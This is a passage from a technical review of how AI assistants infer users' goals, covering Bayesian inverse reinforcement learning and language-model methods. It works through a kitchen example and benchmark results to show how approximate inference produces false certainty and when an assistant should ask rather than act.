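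An assistant choosing between two things needs to know the difference between their rewards, and the sign of the correlation determines whether the fit overstates or understates the uncertainty in that difference. At a correlation of +0.9, the difference has a true variance of 0.2 and the fit gives 0.38, so the assistant is underconfident about which is better. A negative correlation makes it overconfident. If the user carries tea and soup upstairs on one tray, the effort suggests that the two together are worth a lot, but not which one matters more, so the correlation is negative, say −0.9. If the expected reward for tea is one unit higher, the exact posterior gives a probability of 0.70 that the user values tea more, while the factorised fit gives 0.95.

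### Settling on one of two explanations

A single bell curve does worse when two quite different reward functions explain the same demonstrations. Suppose the posterior has two equally probable peaks, ten standard deviations apart. A curve fitted to one peak has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69. The best curve centred between them has a divergence of about 3.3, because it puts a lot of probability where the posterior has almost none. Minimising the divergence therefore selects one peak and drops the other.

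If q matches one peak of the posterior and leaves out the rest, the divergence is −log w, where w is that peak's posterior probability. If the kitchen posterior had a separate peak for each goal, fitting the hot-water bottle would give 0.30 and fitting tea would give 1.51. The hot-water bottle is the better fit, but the optimiser improves q in small steps. If it starts near tea, every small step away makes the fit worse, so it can stop there and leave the assistant nearly certain of a goal to which the exact posterior gives 0.22. Starting the optimiser from several places may find the better peak, but the fit would still leave out the others.

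### Tying the reward to one Q-function

The likelihood of a demonstration depends on the Q-values, and computing these for a new reward function means solving a planning problem. Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL, avoids doing this repeatedly. One neural network outputs a mean and variance for each reward, while another learns a single Q-function. That Q-function implies a reward for each demonstrated step, Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), where γ discounts the future. AVRIL trains the reward distribution to make these implied rewards likely, with a weight λ that the designer sets. Chan and van der Schaar call this kind of joint training "theoretically suspect", because one Q-function cannot reflect a whole distribution of rewards, but it let them apply Bayesian reward inference to real medical data.

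A simple case shows what λ does. Take one state and action with a prior variance of 1, and suppose the implied reward equals the prior mean. The part of the objective that depends on the fitted variance v is

½ [(1 − λ) log v − v]

This is highest at v = 1 − λ. The number of demonstrations cancels out, so the designer's choice of λ determines how certain the assistant becomes. If λ is 1 or more, the variance falls to zero.

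*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) compared AVRIL with a sampling method, ValueWalk, on a grid of nine squares. One square was a goal worth 10 and another a hazard worth −30. After 50 demonstrated steps, ValueWalk's samples included both positive and mildly negative rewards for the goal. Reaching the goal ended the task, so the user might have wanted the goal itself or just a way out of unpleasant squares. AVRIL's distributions were much narrower for some squares, and they made the true rewards of both the goal and the hazard extremely unlikely. Bajgar and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was partly unfair, because AVRIL had no model of the environment and so learned nothing about a hazard that the demonstrations avoided. A version of AVRIL with a model corrected that fault.

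Another test of AVRIL used Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with four possible actions. With the fewest demonstrations, AVRIL's average log probability for the expert's actions was about −10, which corresponds to a probability of about 5 in 100,000. Its predictions tended to become less certain as it saw more demonstrations, although more evidence should usually make them more certain.

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues trace the problem to the single Q-function. They argue that tying the reward to one estimate greatly reduces the reward's variance, because it leaves out the uncertainty about the optimal policy that the true posterior includes. Their method, QVIRL, fits a joint Gaussian to the Q-values, including their correlations. It then derives the rewards by subtracting the discounted value of the best next action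 from each Q-value. The maximum of several Gaussian quantities is not Gaussian, so QVIRL substitutes a Gaussian with approximately the right mean and variance.

They tested the methods on 100 random grids of 64 squares, with five demonstrations of five steps each. They used 5,000 ValueWalk samples as the reference posterior and chose the λ that brought AVRIL closest to the reference on separate grids.

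| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91% | 91% | 73% |
| Distance from ValueWalk's predicted actions (0 to 1) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Score of the resulting policy (random 0, optimal 100) | 75 | 71 | −22 |

QVIRL's intervals are well calibrated, but its predictions of the user's actions are only slightly closer to the reference than AVRIL's. It is also less accurate at the extremes of its reward distribution, which an assistant needs to judge whether a mistake could be serious. When the methods planned for the worst tenth of possible rewards, QVIRL's policy scored 50 on those cases and ValueWalk's scored 62.

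QVIRL still fits a single bell curve to the Q-values, so it cannot represent two widely separated explanations. In continuous environments, the designer must choose how much weight its objective gives the prior term, so its certainty again depends partly on a setting. QVIRL was compared with a reference posterior only on the small grids, and the evidence from continuous environments is about performance. Learning from raw pixels, it averaged 19.7 points on the video game Pong, compared with 20.0 for a strong method that does not track uncertainty.

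### When the belief decides what to ask

False certainty can also make an assistant choose its questions badly. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that chooses where the next demonstration should start. For each starting point, the assistant simulates demonstrations from sampled reward functions and measures how much better each function predicts its own demonstration than the average of all the samples does. It then picks the starting point with the largest expected gain. If all the samples are nearly the same, every gain is close to zero and the assistant has little basis for choosing.

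Bajgar and colleagues tried AVRIL, Chan and van der Schaar's method, but found its uncertainty estimates "unreliable for the purposes of active learning" and used sampling instead. They report this in one sentence of an appendix, without figures, but the later QVIRL experiments support it. With up to 30 requests for demonstrations, QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten. The three papers that criticise AVRIL share a lead author, who also developed ValueWalk and QVIRL, so a test by another group would be useful.

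### Sampling with a Markov chain

Markov chain Monte Carlo samples reward functions by moving through the space of them, proposing and accepting changes in the same way as the Metropolis–Hastings moves that rejuvenate particles. Over a long enough run, the share of time the chain spends in a region matches that region's posterior probability, whatever the posterior's shape.

Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, divides the possible rewards into a fine grid and proposes moves to neighbouring points. It keeps track of the optimal policy and replans only when a change in the rewards makes some other action better. Random moves like these are inefficient because small ones produce nearly identical samples and the algorithm usually rejects large ones.

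ValueWalk proposes Q-values instead and calculates the rewards from them, which avoids replanning. This also makes the slope of the posterior easy to compute, and ValueWalk uses the slope to make long moves that it is still likely to accept. The table gives the seconds per effective sample, which is the equivalent of one independent draw. The middle row is PolicyWalk with the same kind of slope-guided moves.

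| Method | Grid of 9 squares | Grid of 36 squares | Grid of 144 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with slopes | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours on control tasks with continuous states, while AVRIL took one to five minutes. An assistant helping someone in a kitchen cannot wait hours for each update. Bajgar and colleagues also found ValueWalk unsuitable for one of the two environments in their 2024 active-learning study, so they used PolicyWalk there.

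A chain gives the right probabilities only if it moves between the competing explanations often enough, which statisticians call mixing. Suppose the kitchen chain starts at rewards that favour tea and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving them at each step. After 1,000 steps, it has a 0.90 probability of still being there. In that case, the assistant would report that the user certainly wants tea. The samples would look fine, because they vary within the peak and the algorithm accepts a normal share of its proposals. Following the slope helps little, because the slope leads back towards the same peak.

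Running several chains from different starting points can reveal the problem, but pooling them doesn't give the right probabilities, because the result depends on where the chains started. If five chains stay on tea and five on the hot-water bottle, pooling gives each goal 0.5, while the exact posterior gives tea 0.22 and the hot-water bottle 0.74.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that PolicyWalk mixes quickly, with the number of steps growing as the square of the number of states. Their proof requires a uniform prior and a limit on the size of the rewards that shrinks as the number of states grows. Under these conditions, the posterior density can vary only by a bounded factor, so a chain can't get trapped by regions of very low density. They argue that the limit is harmless because the rewards can be scaled up afterwards without changing the optimal policy. But if β stays fixed, small rewards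 make the modelled user choose almost at random, and raising β to compensate brings back the regions of very low density. Chan and van der Schaar also note that the guarantee fails for infinite state spaces and soon becomes uninformative for large finite ones.

On the nine-square grid, samples from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk did not differ significantly for any of the nine rewards, so it is unlikely that either chain was stuck. The concern that chains may get stuck in larger problems is based on how the algorithms work, since these comparisons do not measure how often that happens.

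### A margin for too few samples

A robot that learns from demonstrations has to decide when it has seen enough. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) bases this decision on regret, which is how much worse the robot's policy is than the best one. The paper scales regret so that 0 is optimal and 1 is as bad as acting at random. The robot computes its regret under each sampled reward function and estimates the value-at-risk, the level that regret stays below with a chosen probability α.

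With 100 samples and α at 0.95, the obvious estimate is the 95th smallest regret, but it may be too low by chance. If the samples are independent, the probability that the jth smallest of n exceeds the true value-at-risk is

Σ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to j − 1

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples from n. This gives only 0.38 for the 95th smallest, but 0.96 for the 99th. Trinh and colleagues choose a position high enough to give 95 per cent confidence, and the robot stops asking for demonstrations when the regret at that position falls below a threshold. With fewer than 59 samples, even the largest regret is not a safe enough bound.

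In simulations on a small grid with four kinds of square, the method's bound was at least as high as the true regret in almost every case. In a study with 11 people, the robot needed demonstrations in 22 per cent of the grid's squares with this method, compared with 45 and 64 per cent with two simpler stopping rules. The participants' ratings of the resulting policies did not differ significantly.

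The formula assumes independent samples, but successive samples from a chain are correlated. If 100 samples carry only as much information as ten independent ones, even the largest sampled regret exceeds the true value-at-risk only about 40 per cent of the time. Trinh and colleagues rely on Ramachandran and Amir's mixing guarantee, but its proof does not cover the normalised feature weights they sample.

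*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) has a similar gap between its proof and its working algorithm. It proves a limit on the expected number of demonstrations needed before the posterior probability of high regret falls below a chosen level. The proof uses the exact posterior, but the algorithm uses samples. In one test on a 100-square grid, the policy met the standard within 50 requests and its true regret was zero, so its confidence was justified there.

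This kind of margin can't account for a peak the chain never visited. If the kitchen chain stays on tea, bringing tea has zero regret under all 100 samples. The 99th smallest regret is therefore also zero, so the assistant stops asking and makes tea. Under the exact posterior, however, the user wants a hot-water bottle with probability 0.74. More samples from the same chain would only make the assistant more confident in the wrong bound.

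## Language models as judges of what the user wants

A language model can judge a user's goal from a plain description of what the user said and did, without a hand-built user model or hours of sampling. Designers use language models in three ways, and each replaces a different part of Bayes' rule.

| What the language model does | What it replaces | How it can create false certainty |
|---|---|---|
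| Proposes goals | The list of goals in the sum | It words one goal in several ways, and each wording collects probability |
| Scores how well each goal fits the user's behaviour | The likelihood, and sometimes the prior | The scores are not probabilities of actions, or the system counts the same action twice |
| States the probabilities itself | The whole calculation | No calculation ties the numbers to the evidence, and training can push them towards 0 and 1 |

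### One goal in several wordings

Suppose the kitchen assistant asks a language model for ten hypotheses about what the user wants. Seven describe the same goal, tea, in different words, such as "wants a cup of tea" and "is making a brew". The other three are coffee, soup and the hot-water bottle. If the assistant gives each hypothesis the full prior and likelihood of its goal, it counts tea seven times and calculates a probability of 0.67 for tea, while the exact posterior is 0.22.

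Importance weights would correct this because they divide by the probability of proposing tea. With a language model, that probability is a sum over every possible wording of tea, and most commercial models do not provide output probabilities. The practical alternative is to merge hypotheses that mean the same thing before scoring them. Overlapping goals, such as "tea" and "a hot drink", are harder to handle because neither can replace the other.

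### Thought-tracing

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar et al., 2025) describes thought-tracing, a system that tracks what one person in a story believes and wants. It is modelled on a particle filter and uses a language model both to propose hypotheses and to score them. The language model writes four hypotheses about the person's state of mind. After each new action, it rewrites every hypothesis in light of the story so far and grades how likely the action would be if that hypothesis were true. The system resamples the hypotheses when the effective sample size is low and paraphrases them when their texts become too similar. The language model then sums up the weighted hypotheses in prose.

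A standard particle filter would update the weight of a hypothesis h after an action a like this:

new weight = old weight × P(h | previous h) × P(a | h) / q(h | previous h, a)

Here q is the probability that the language model proposes h. Thought-tracing keeps only P(a | h), partly because the other terms need output probabilities that are seldom available. As a result, it can count the latest action twice. The language model is given the action before it writes the hypotheses, so it tends to write ones that explain the action, and those hypotheses then get higher grades for explaining it. In the kitchen example, if the proposals already matched the exact posterior, multiplying in the likelihoods of all three actions again would raise the probability of the hot-water bottle from 0.74 to 0.99.

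Leaving out the old weight has the opposite effect. Evidence from an earlier action still counts only if it triggered resampling or if the language model used it when rewriting the hypotheses.

The language model grades each action on a six-point scale from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". Kim and colleagues found that this worked better than using the model's output probabilities. But the scale understates strong evidence. If the lowest grade counts as 0.1, no action can favour one goal over another by more than nine to one. Opening the bedroom cupboard would then raise the probability that the user wants the hot-water bottle from 0.06 to only 0.38, when the correct figure is 0.67.

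Grades can also favor one goal over another when the user's action is equally likely under both. For example, a user who wants tea and a user who wants a hot-water bottle may be equally likely to fill the kettle, but a scorer might rate that action as more likely for tea.

Paraphrasing does not bring back a goal that has dropped out of all the hypotheses. If all four hypotheses are about tea, paraphrasing produces four new descriptions of wanting tea, which may then pass the similarity check. The rewriting step could still replace one of them after a surprising action, because the language model is given the whole story.

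The experiments measured only accuracy. On MMToM-QA, a set of questions about a person searching a home, thought-tracing raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 56.5 to 60.0 per cent, and to 69.0 per cent when the model also reasoned step by step before answering. But on the questions about goals, thought-tracing without step-by-step reasoning lowered the accuracy of all four models tested. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 39.8 to 37.8 per cent, and both scores are below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

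Kim and colleagues identified one cause. When the person kept coming across an object without taking it, the models often hypothesised that the person wanted it. Leaving the object is evidence that the person does not want it, as when the kitchen user walks past the coffee jar. More particles would not help if the language model made the same mistake in all of them.

The weights did carry some information, since replacing them with equal weights cost between 2 and 9 percentage points on this test.

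### Choosing the user model that sounds most certain

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to Bayes' rule. A language model proposes a few values for each hidden quantity, such as the person's goal or belief, and estimates the conditional probabilities that connect them to the person's actions. The system then sums over the proposed values.

AutoToM also chooses the user model. It starts with the last action and as few hidden quantities as possible. It adds further quantities and earlier actions until this score is high enough:

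U = −H − α × (number of hidden quantities)

H is the entropy of the probabilities over possible answers, so it is low when one answer dominates. The constant α sets the size of the penalty for a more complex model. In an example about a florist with two possible beliefs, the threshold is −0.693 and the first model's penalty is 0.04. That model would pass once one answer reached a probability of about 0.64.

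More certain models get higher scores, whether or not the evidence justifies their certainty. A standard Bayesian comparison would instead score user models by how well they predict the person's actions. Suppose two answers should each have a probability of 0.5, and four candidate models estimate the log odds with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The most certain of the four will typically give one answer a probability of about 0.80.

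This shortcut does not seem to hurt accuracy much. Across five benchmarks, AutoToM answered 80.9 per cent of questions correctly, against 82.7 per cent when people specified the user model and 63.4 per cent for GPT-4o alone. Using every action in the story lowered accuracy, probably because some actions were distracting. But these tests measured only accuracy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AutoToM sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, and that its likelihoods can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar.

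### Small scoring errors over many actions

A larger language model may score actions better, but training it for the task takes a lot of computation. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a small model and uses it to steer a large one. For each action, the method multiplies the large model's probability by the ratio of the small model's probability after training to its probability before training, then normalises the results. For example, if the large model gives one of two actions a probability of 0.6, and training raised the small model's probability for that action from 0.4 to 0.8, the steered probability is 0.9.

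The planner compares two hypotheses by adding the log ratios of their action probabilities and picks the one with the higher total. The paper's equations include an approximation error at every step, and these errors can add up as errors in estimated costs do. Over the 36 or so actions in an MMToM-QA video, a steady error of 0.1 per action in the log ratio would turn even odds into a probability of 0.97.

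With a 405-billion-parameter model, the planner answered 81.3 per cent of the questions correctly. Without steering, the same model scored 69.4 per cent overall and only 21 per cent on one of the four kinds of goal question. Steering raised the latter score to about 76 per cent. Because the questions had two choices, a score so far below 50 per cent means that the model consistently favoured the wrong goal despite its size.

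*Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds rules about which evidence may affect which score. Its system, PIP-ToM, raises or lowers an existing inference method's local scores according to what the person could have seen. It never counts one record as both support and contradiction in the same term. When researchers moved an object without the person seeing it, keeping a separate record of what the person had seen raised accuracy about the person's beliefs from 22 to 99 per cent.

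The table shows accuracy on the goal questions in MMToM-QA. The score for thought-tracing comes from a subset in which letters replace the names of rooms and objects.

| Method | Language model | Correct goal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | GPT-4o | 32.3 |
| Direct answer | GPT-5.4 | 49.7 |
| Thought-tracing | GPT-4o | 37.8 |
| AutoToM | GPT-4o | 69.3 |
| Steered planner | Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 76.9 |
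| PIP-ToM | GPT-4o | 90.3 |
| People | | 88.5 |

GPT-5.4 answered 98 per cent of the questions about beliefs correctly but did no better than guessing on questions about goals. Structured inference closes most of that gap. None of these figures measures the confidence each method assigned to its wrong answers. Liao and colleagues call their adjustments "calibration", but they warn that the resulting score may not be a calibrated posterior probability.

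### Training a model to state probabilities

Systems that call a language model many times for each action are too slow for live assistance. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train small models to write out several goals, with a probability for each, in a single step. The training does not need a record of what people actually wanted. If the model lists hypotheses m with probabilities q, its reward is

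R = Σ q log [P(a | m) × P(m)] − Σ q log q

A planner or another language model supplies the likelihood P(a | m). The prior P(m) is uniform or comes from a language model. The last term, including its minus sign, is an entropy bonus for spreading probability over several goals.

For a fixed list of different goals, the reward is highest when the stated probabilities equal the posterior over that list. Without the entropy bonus, the reward is highest when the model assigns all the probability to the goal it considers most likely. In the kitchen example, the model would report the hot-water bottle with a probability of 1 instead of 0.74.

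The researchers tested this by removing parts of the method and running what remained in a simulated home, where a helper fetched objects for someone doing household tasks. The table shows how much faster the pair worked than the person did alone.

| Version | Speedup (%) |
|---|---|
| Full MindZero | 19.1 |
| Without a model of the prior | 17.0 |
| With one hypothesis | 10.3 |
| Without the entropy bonus | 5.2 |

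Zhang and colleagues attribute the last result to early overconfidence in one prediction. The mathematics and the lost time both support this, but we cannot tell from speed whether the full version's probabilities are calibrated.

The reward formula also has no term that merges duplicate goals. If the kitchen model is allowed two hypotheses, listing the hot-water bottle and tea earns a reward of at most log 0.0156, but listing the hot-water bottle in two wordings earns log 0.024. In the household experiments, a fixed output format and a prompt asking for diverse goals make such duplicates less likely.

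A short list can also force the model to overstate its confidence. In a grid-world test, the person wanted to bring together two of eight objects, so there were 28 possible pairs. MindZero could list only two pairs, and their probabilities had to add up to one. Before the person moves, any two pairs should together have a probability of only 7 per cent under the uniform prior.

The trained MindZero model still helped real people. In a study with 12 participants, it made household tasks 19.7 per cent faster, compared with 2.6 per cent for the same model before training. Google's Gemini-3-Flash made them 23.4 per cent faster, which was not significantly different from MindZero's result. For the household tasks, MindZero learned from likelihoods and priors that a larger language model had estimated, so it may have learned that model's biases too.

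### Beliefs taken straight from a model

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of over-certainty. It tested language models on film recommendations and on 20 Questions, in which a player identifies something, such as a famous person, by asking questions. Before the first question, the models' own beliefs were "typically heavily overconfident" about a few possibilities, even with careful prompting and settings that made the output more random.

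Adding the earlier questions and answers to the prompt did not fix this. GPT-4o often suggested candidates that contradicted the answers it had received, and it became confident too early. Both problems got worse as the conversation got longer.

A language model's probabilities may be inconsistent with one another. A designer can ask the model for a goal and then for the answer a user with that goal would give, or ask for the answer first and then the goal. The two orders generally imply different joint probabilities for goals and answers, but Bayes' rule requires them to agree. The probability obtained by asking "what does the user want?" may therefore not be the posterior of any single user model.

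BED-LLM therefore gives the candidates it keeps equal probabilities instead of using the model's stated confidence in each. To get these candidates, it asks the model for varied batches, removes duplicates and deletes any that make an earlier answer too unlikely. It then picks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. On average, the method raised the success rate in 20 Questions by 37.4 percentage points over direct prompting. This gain also reflects the better choice of questions, so it does not measure how much harm the overconfidence did.

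Filtering can also produce false certainty if the cut-off is too strict. Suppose the kitchen assistant filtered the user's possible goals by the likelihood of each action. With a cut-off of 0.01, all four goals would survive, each with a probability of 0.25. With a cut-off of 0.03, the bedroom cupboard would eliminate every goal except the hot-water bottle, and the assistant would be certain that the user wanted it.

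### Teaching a model to update like a Bayesian

Training can improve how a model uses evidence. Qiu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to imitate a Bayesian assistant that recommends flights. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. The user's preferences cover departure time, duration, stops and price, with five possible weights for each. That gives at most 625 combinations, few enough to compute the exact posterior.

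*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the resulting models, mainly a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. After training on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, Gemma-2 made the same choice as the assistant 84 per cent of the time. A version trained on the user's true choices matched the assistant's choice 69 per cent of the time, and the untrained model's rate was close to the 33 per cent expected by chance.

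The model trained on the assistant's recommendations also tracked the assistant's uncertainty better than the version trained on true choices. The entropy of its choice probabilities had a correlation of 0.61 with the entropy of the assistant's, compared with 0.30 for the other version. When it was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52 per cent to the assistant's second choice and 17 per cent to the assistant's last.

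Both trained models were more decisive than the Bayesian assistant, in that they put more probability on the flight they chose. This matters if an assistant treats such a number as the probability that the user wants that option. If training doubled all the log odds in the kitchen example, the probability of the hot-water bottle would rise from 0.74 to 0.92 without any new evidence.

The training method probably explains the result for one of the two models. The Bayesian assistant recommended one flight in each round, so a model that imitated it perfectly would give that flight a probability of 1 even if the next best was almost as good. That probability would reflect certainty about what the assistant would recommend rather than about what the user prefers.

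Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear probes to read the model's beliefs about the user's preferences from its internal activity. After five rounds, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the decoded beliefs and the exact posterior was 0.35 for the model trained on recommendations and 0.45 for the one trained on true choices. These figures measure approximation error directly, but they don't separate overconfidence from other errors. The tests of the larger systems compare answers with the truth or measure task success, so their results don't show whether an error comes from a poor approximation or a poor user model.

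### Early assumptions in a conversation

A user often explains a request over several messages, so an assistant has to revise its first guess. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) reported that models make assumptions early in a conversation and then fail to revise them. The growing overconfidence that Choudhury and colleagues found in 20 Questions fits this pattern. Asking a model to correct itself may not help. When Kim and colleagues added a self-correction step to thought-tracing, accuracy fell in eight of nine comparisons.

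An assistant can give early messages too much influence by counting them again at every turn. Suppose it scores each goal against the whole conversation after every message, then multiplies the result by its previous belief. After ten turns, it has counted the first message ten times. If that message favoured the wrong goal by 2 to 1 and the other nine were uninformative, the assistant would put the odds of that goal at 1,024 to 1, a probability of 0.999. Counting the message once would give a probability of 0.67.

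An assistant that sticks to its first guess resembles a particle filter that has resampled down to one goal, but for most language models this is only an analogy. Unlike such a filter, a language model usually has the whole conversation in its input at every turn, so the evidence for a neglected goal is still available. Thought-tracing is closer to an actual particle filter because it keeps and resamples a small set of hypotheses.

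Language models can also revise their guesses about what the user wants too often. In MindZero's grid world, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash kept switching their predictions of the person's goal, so the helper kept changing direction and saved the person no time.

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants with simulated users who leave things out, make mistakes and change their minds without fully saying so. Each user has limited patience, and every question uses up some of it. In the main tests, which used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an assistant that never asked questions completed 52.5 per cent of shopping tasks. The best assistant, which asked questions and learned from earlier tasks, completed 58.0 per cent. Asking helped more in a retail customer-service test, where success rose from 49.9 to as much as 71.6 per cent.

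The benchmark measures how often an assistant fails with a solution that still fits a goal the user has dropped. In the shopping tests, the rate was 9.7 per cent for the assistant that never asked questions and between 4.4 and 8.4 per cent for seven published methods that did. The method with the fewest outdated solutions also completed the fewest tasks, so avoiding old goals was not enough to find the new one. The benchmark does not measure how confident the assistants were, and an assistant may pursue an old goal because it is too sure of it or because the user never gave it a reason to doubt it.

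The same researchers analysed 16,596 conversations with a deployed assistant. Of the conversations on which two automated judges agreed, 23.7 per cent showed some mismatch between the request and what the user intended. In those conversations, an assistant that was confident the user meant the request literally would often have been wrong.

### Asking the model whether the request is clear

A single confidence score can be low because the task is difficult or because the user left something out, but only the second is a reason to ask the user a question. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the model separately score its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request at each step. The uncertainty score is 0 if the goal is fully specified, 0.5 if at least one detail is open, and 1 if critical details are missing. At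 0.5 or above, the assistant must ask for clarification.

This approach has a language model judge the wording of the request instead of computing a posterior over the user's goals. It can reveal that a colour or size is missing, but it gives no probabilities for the possible colours. It may also fail to flag a request that is clear but does not match what the user wants.

Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in a shopping test and a simulated household, then compared methods on five language models. On the household tasks, separating the two scores improved the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and unnecessary questions, by an average of 73 per cent over a basic method with one confidence score. The extra instructions may reduce task success, which averaged 27.0 per cent across all the tests with two scores and 28.6 per cent with the basic method.

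The models' confidence in their actions was poorly calibrated. GPT-5.1 was overconfident with every method on all five benchmarks, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its success rate ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. These figures compare confidence with whether the whole task succeeded. An assistant that understood the user perfectly but could not operate the website would also count as overconfident, so the figures do not show how wrong the model's beliefs about the user's goals were.

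A confidence score can also appear more informative than it is. On the standard household tasks, the product of GPT-5.1's confidence scores across steps, adjusted for length, predicted success very well. Random numbers used in place of those scores predicted success almost as well or better, because the result still depended on how many steps the assistant had taken.

The request score worked better with some models and tasks than with others. In the household test, GPT-5.1 asked about 48 per cent of the incomplete requests, and 94 per cent of its questions were justified. In the shopping test, it asked about only 11 per cent of the incomplete requests, and most of its questions were about requests that were already complete. GLM-4.7, another language model, asked about 83 per cent of the incomplete shopping requests.

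## From a wrong belief to a wrong action

An assistant that gives tea a probability of 0.88 must still decide whether to make it or ask first. Suppose that acting on the right goal is worth B to the user, acting on a wrong one costs L, and a question costs c in time and annoyance but always gets a clear answer. If the assistant's best guess has probability p, acting is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average and asking is worth B − c. Acting is therefore better when

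p > 1 − c / (B + L)

In the kitchen example, if B and L are both 10 and c is 3, the threshold is 0.85. The confidence of the particle filter that missed the hot-water bottle in its initial draw is just above that threshold.

| Belief | Best guess | Probability | Estimated value of acting | Value of asking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that missed the hot-water bottle | Tea | 0.88 | 7.5 | 7 | Act |
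| Exact posterior | Hot-water bottle | 0.74 | 4.9 | 7 | Ask |

The filter's estimate for making tea is 7.5, but the exact posterior gives tea a probability of only 0.22, so making it is really worth about −5.5. Making tea without asking therefore leaves the user 12.5 worse off on average than asking would. Ten random draws miss the hot-water bottle in six runs out of ten. If all of those runs ended in tea and all the others in a question, the assistant would average about −0.5 per user, compared with 7 for an assistant that did no inference and always asked.

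Equivalently, the assistant should ask when (1 − p)(B + L) > c. The left side is the value of information, meaning how much better the user would do, on average, if the assistant learned the goal before acting. It is 5.1 under the exact posterior but 2.5 under the filter's belief, so a question with c = 3 no longer seems worthwhile.

Eric Horvitz worked out thresholds of this kind in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His LookOut system read a user's email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and compared the expected utilities of acting, asking and doing nothing. In the kitchen example, doing nothing has a utility of 0, so acting is better when p is above 0.5.

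A wrong best guess does not always lead to a wrong action. The assistant that cut its plan search short also favoured tea, but gave it a probability of only 0.80, so it would ask and find out what the user wanted. False certainty can do harm even when the best guess is right. The assistant that drew goals from a proposal and corrected for it with importance weights gave the hot-water bottle a probability of at least 0.91 in every run that included it. It would then fetch the bottle without asking, which is worth 4.9 on average, or 2.1 less than asking.

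Higher stakes protect the user from moderate overconfidence because they raise the probability the assistant needs before it acts without asking. If the loss from a mistake were 90 instead of 10, the threshold would be 0.97 and the assistant using the filter would ask. But a filter whose particles are all on one goal gives that goal a probability of exactly 1. The threshold stays below 1 as long as asking carries any loss, so this assistant acts without asking, however large the loss from a mistake.

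### Helping with several goals at once

Often an assistant can do something useful before it knows the goal. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, describe a system called CLIPS that does this. It assumes that the user has a joint plan for both of them and sometimes mentions part of it, as in "Can you pass me the red key?" CLIPS infers the goal from the user's actions and words, with a language model supplying the likelihood of the words. It then chooses the action a that minimises

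Σ wᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

Here wᵢ is the probability of the i-th combination of goal and plan, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the estimated cost of reaching that goal if the assistant takes action a now.

In one of the paper's test problems, called "safe assistance", a player asks the assistant to unlock a red door, but there are two. Door 3 leads to both the blue gem and the green gem, while Door 2 does not. CLIPS unlocks Door 3. To illustrate why with invented step counts, suppose the player is equally likely to want either gem. Through Door 3, either gem takes 7 steps to reach. Through Door 2, the green gem takes 5 steps and the blue gem takes 15, because the player has to go back. The expected number of steps is therefore 7 for Door 3 and 10 for Door 2. An assistant that had become certain, without good reason, that the player wanted the green gem would compare 7 with 5 and unlock Door 2. Half the time, the player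 would want the blue gem and need 15 steps.

When the goals share an action, false certainty does no harm. Switching on the kettle helps with tea, coffee and the hot-water bottle, which together have a probability of 0.98 under the exact posterior. The filter that missed the bottle gives tea and coffee a combined 0.93, so an assistant using it would switch on the kettle too. The two beliefs lead to different actions only when the assistant has to fetch something.

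Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a version of Doors, Keys & Gems with an assistant and 25 in a simulated household. In the gem problems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, but 97 per cent of the keys and doors it chose were right. A version that used only the instruction gave the true goal an average probability of 0.55, and one that used only the actions gave it 0.31. CLIPS's choices had a correlation of 0.96 with those of 100 human participants. In both settings, the other methods took between 1.26 and 1.68 times as many steps to reach the goal.

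CLIPS can thus give good help while still uncertain about the goal. In these tests, however, it listed every goal instead of sampling, so its decision rule was exposed to little approximation error. The results do not show how well the rule works when the belief no longer includes the right goal.

### When help changes the evidence

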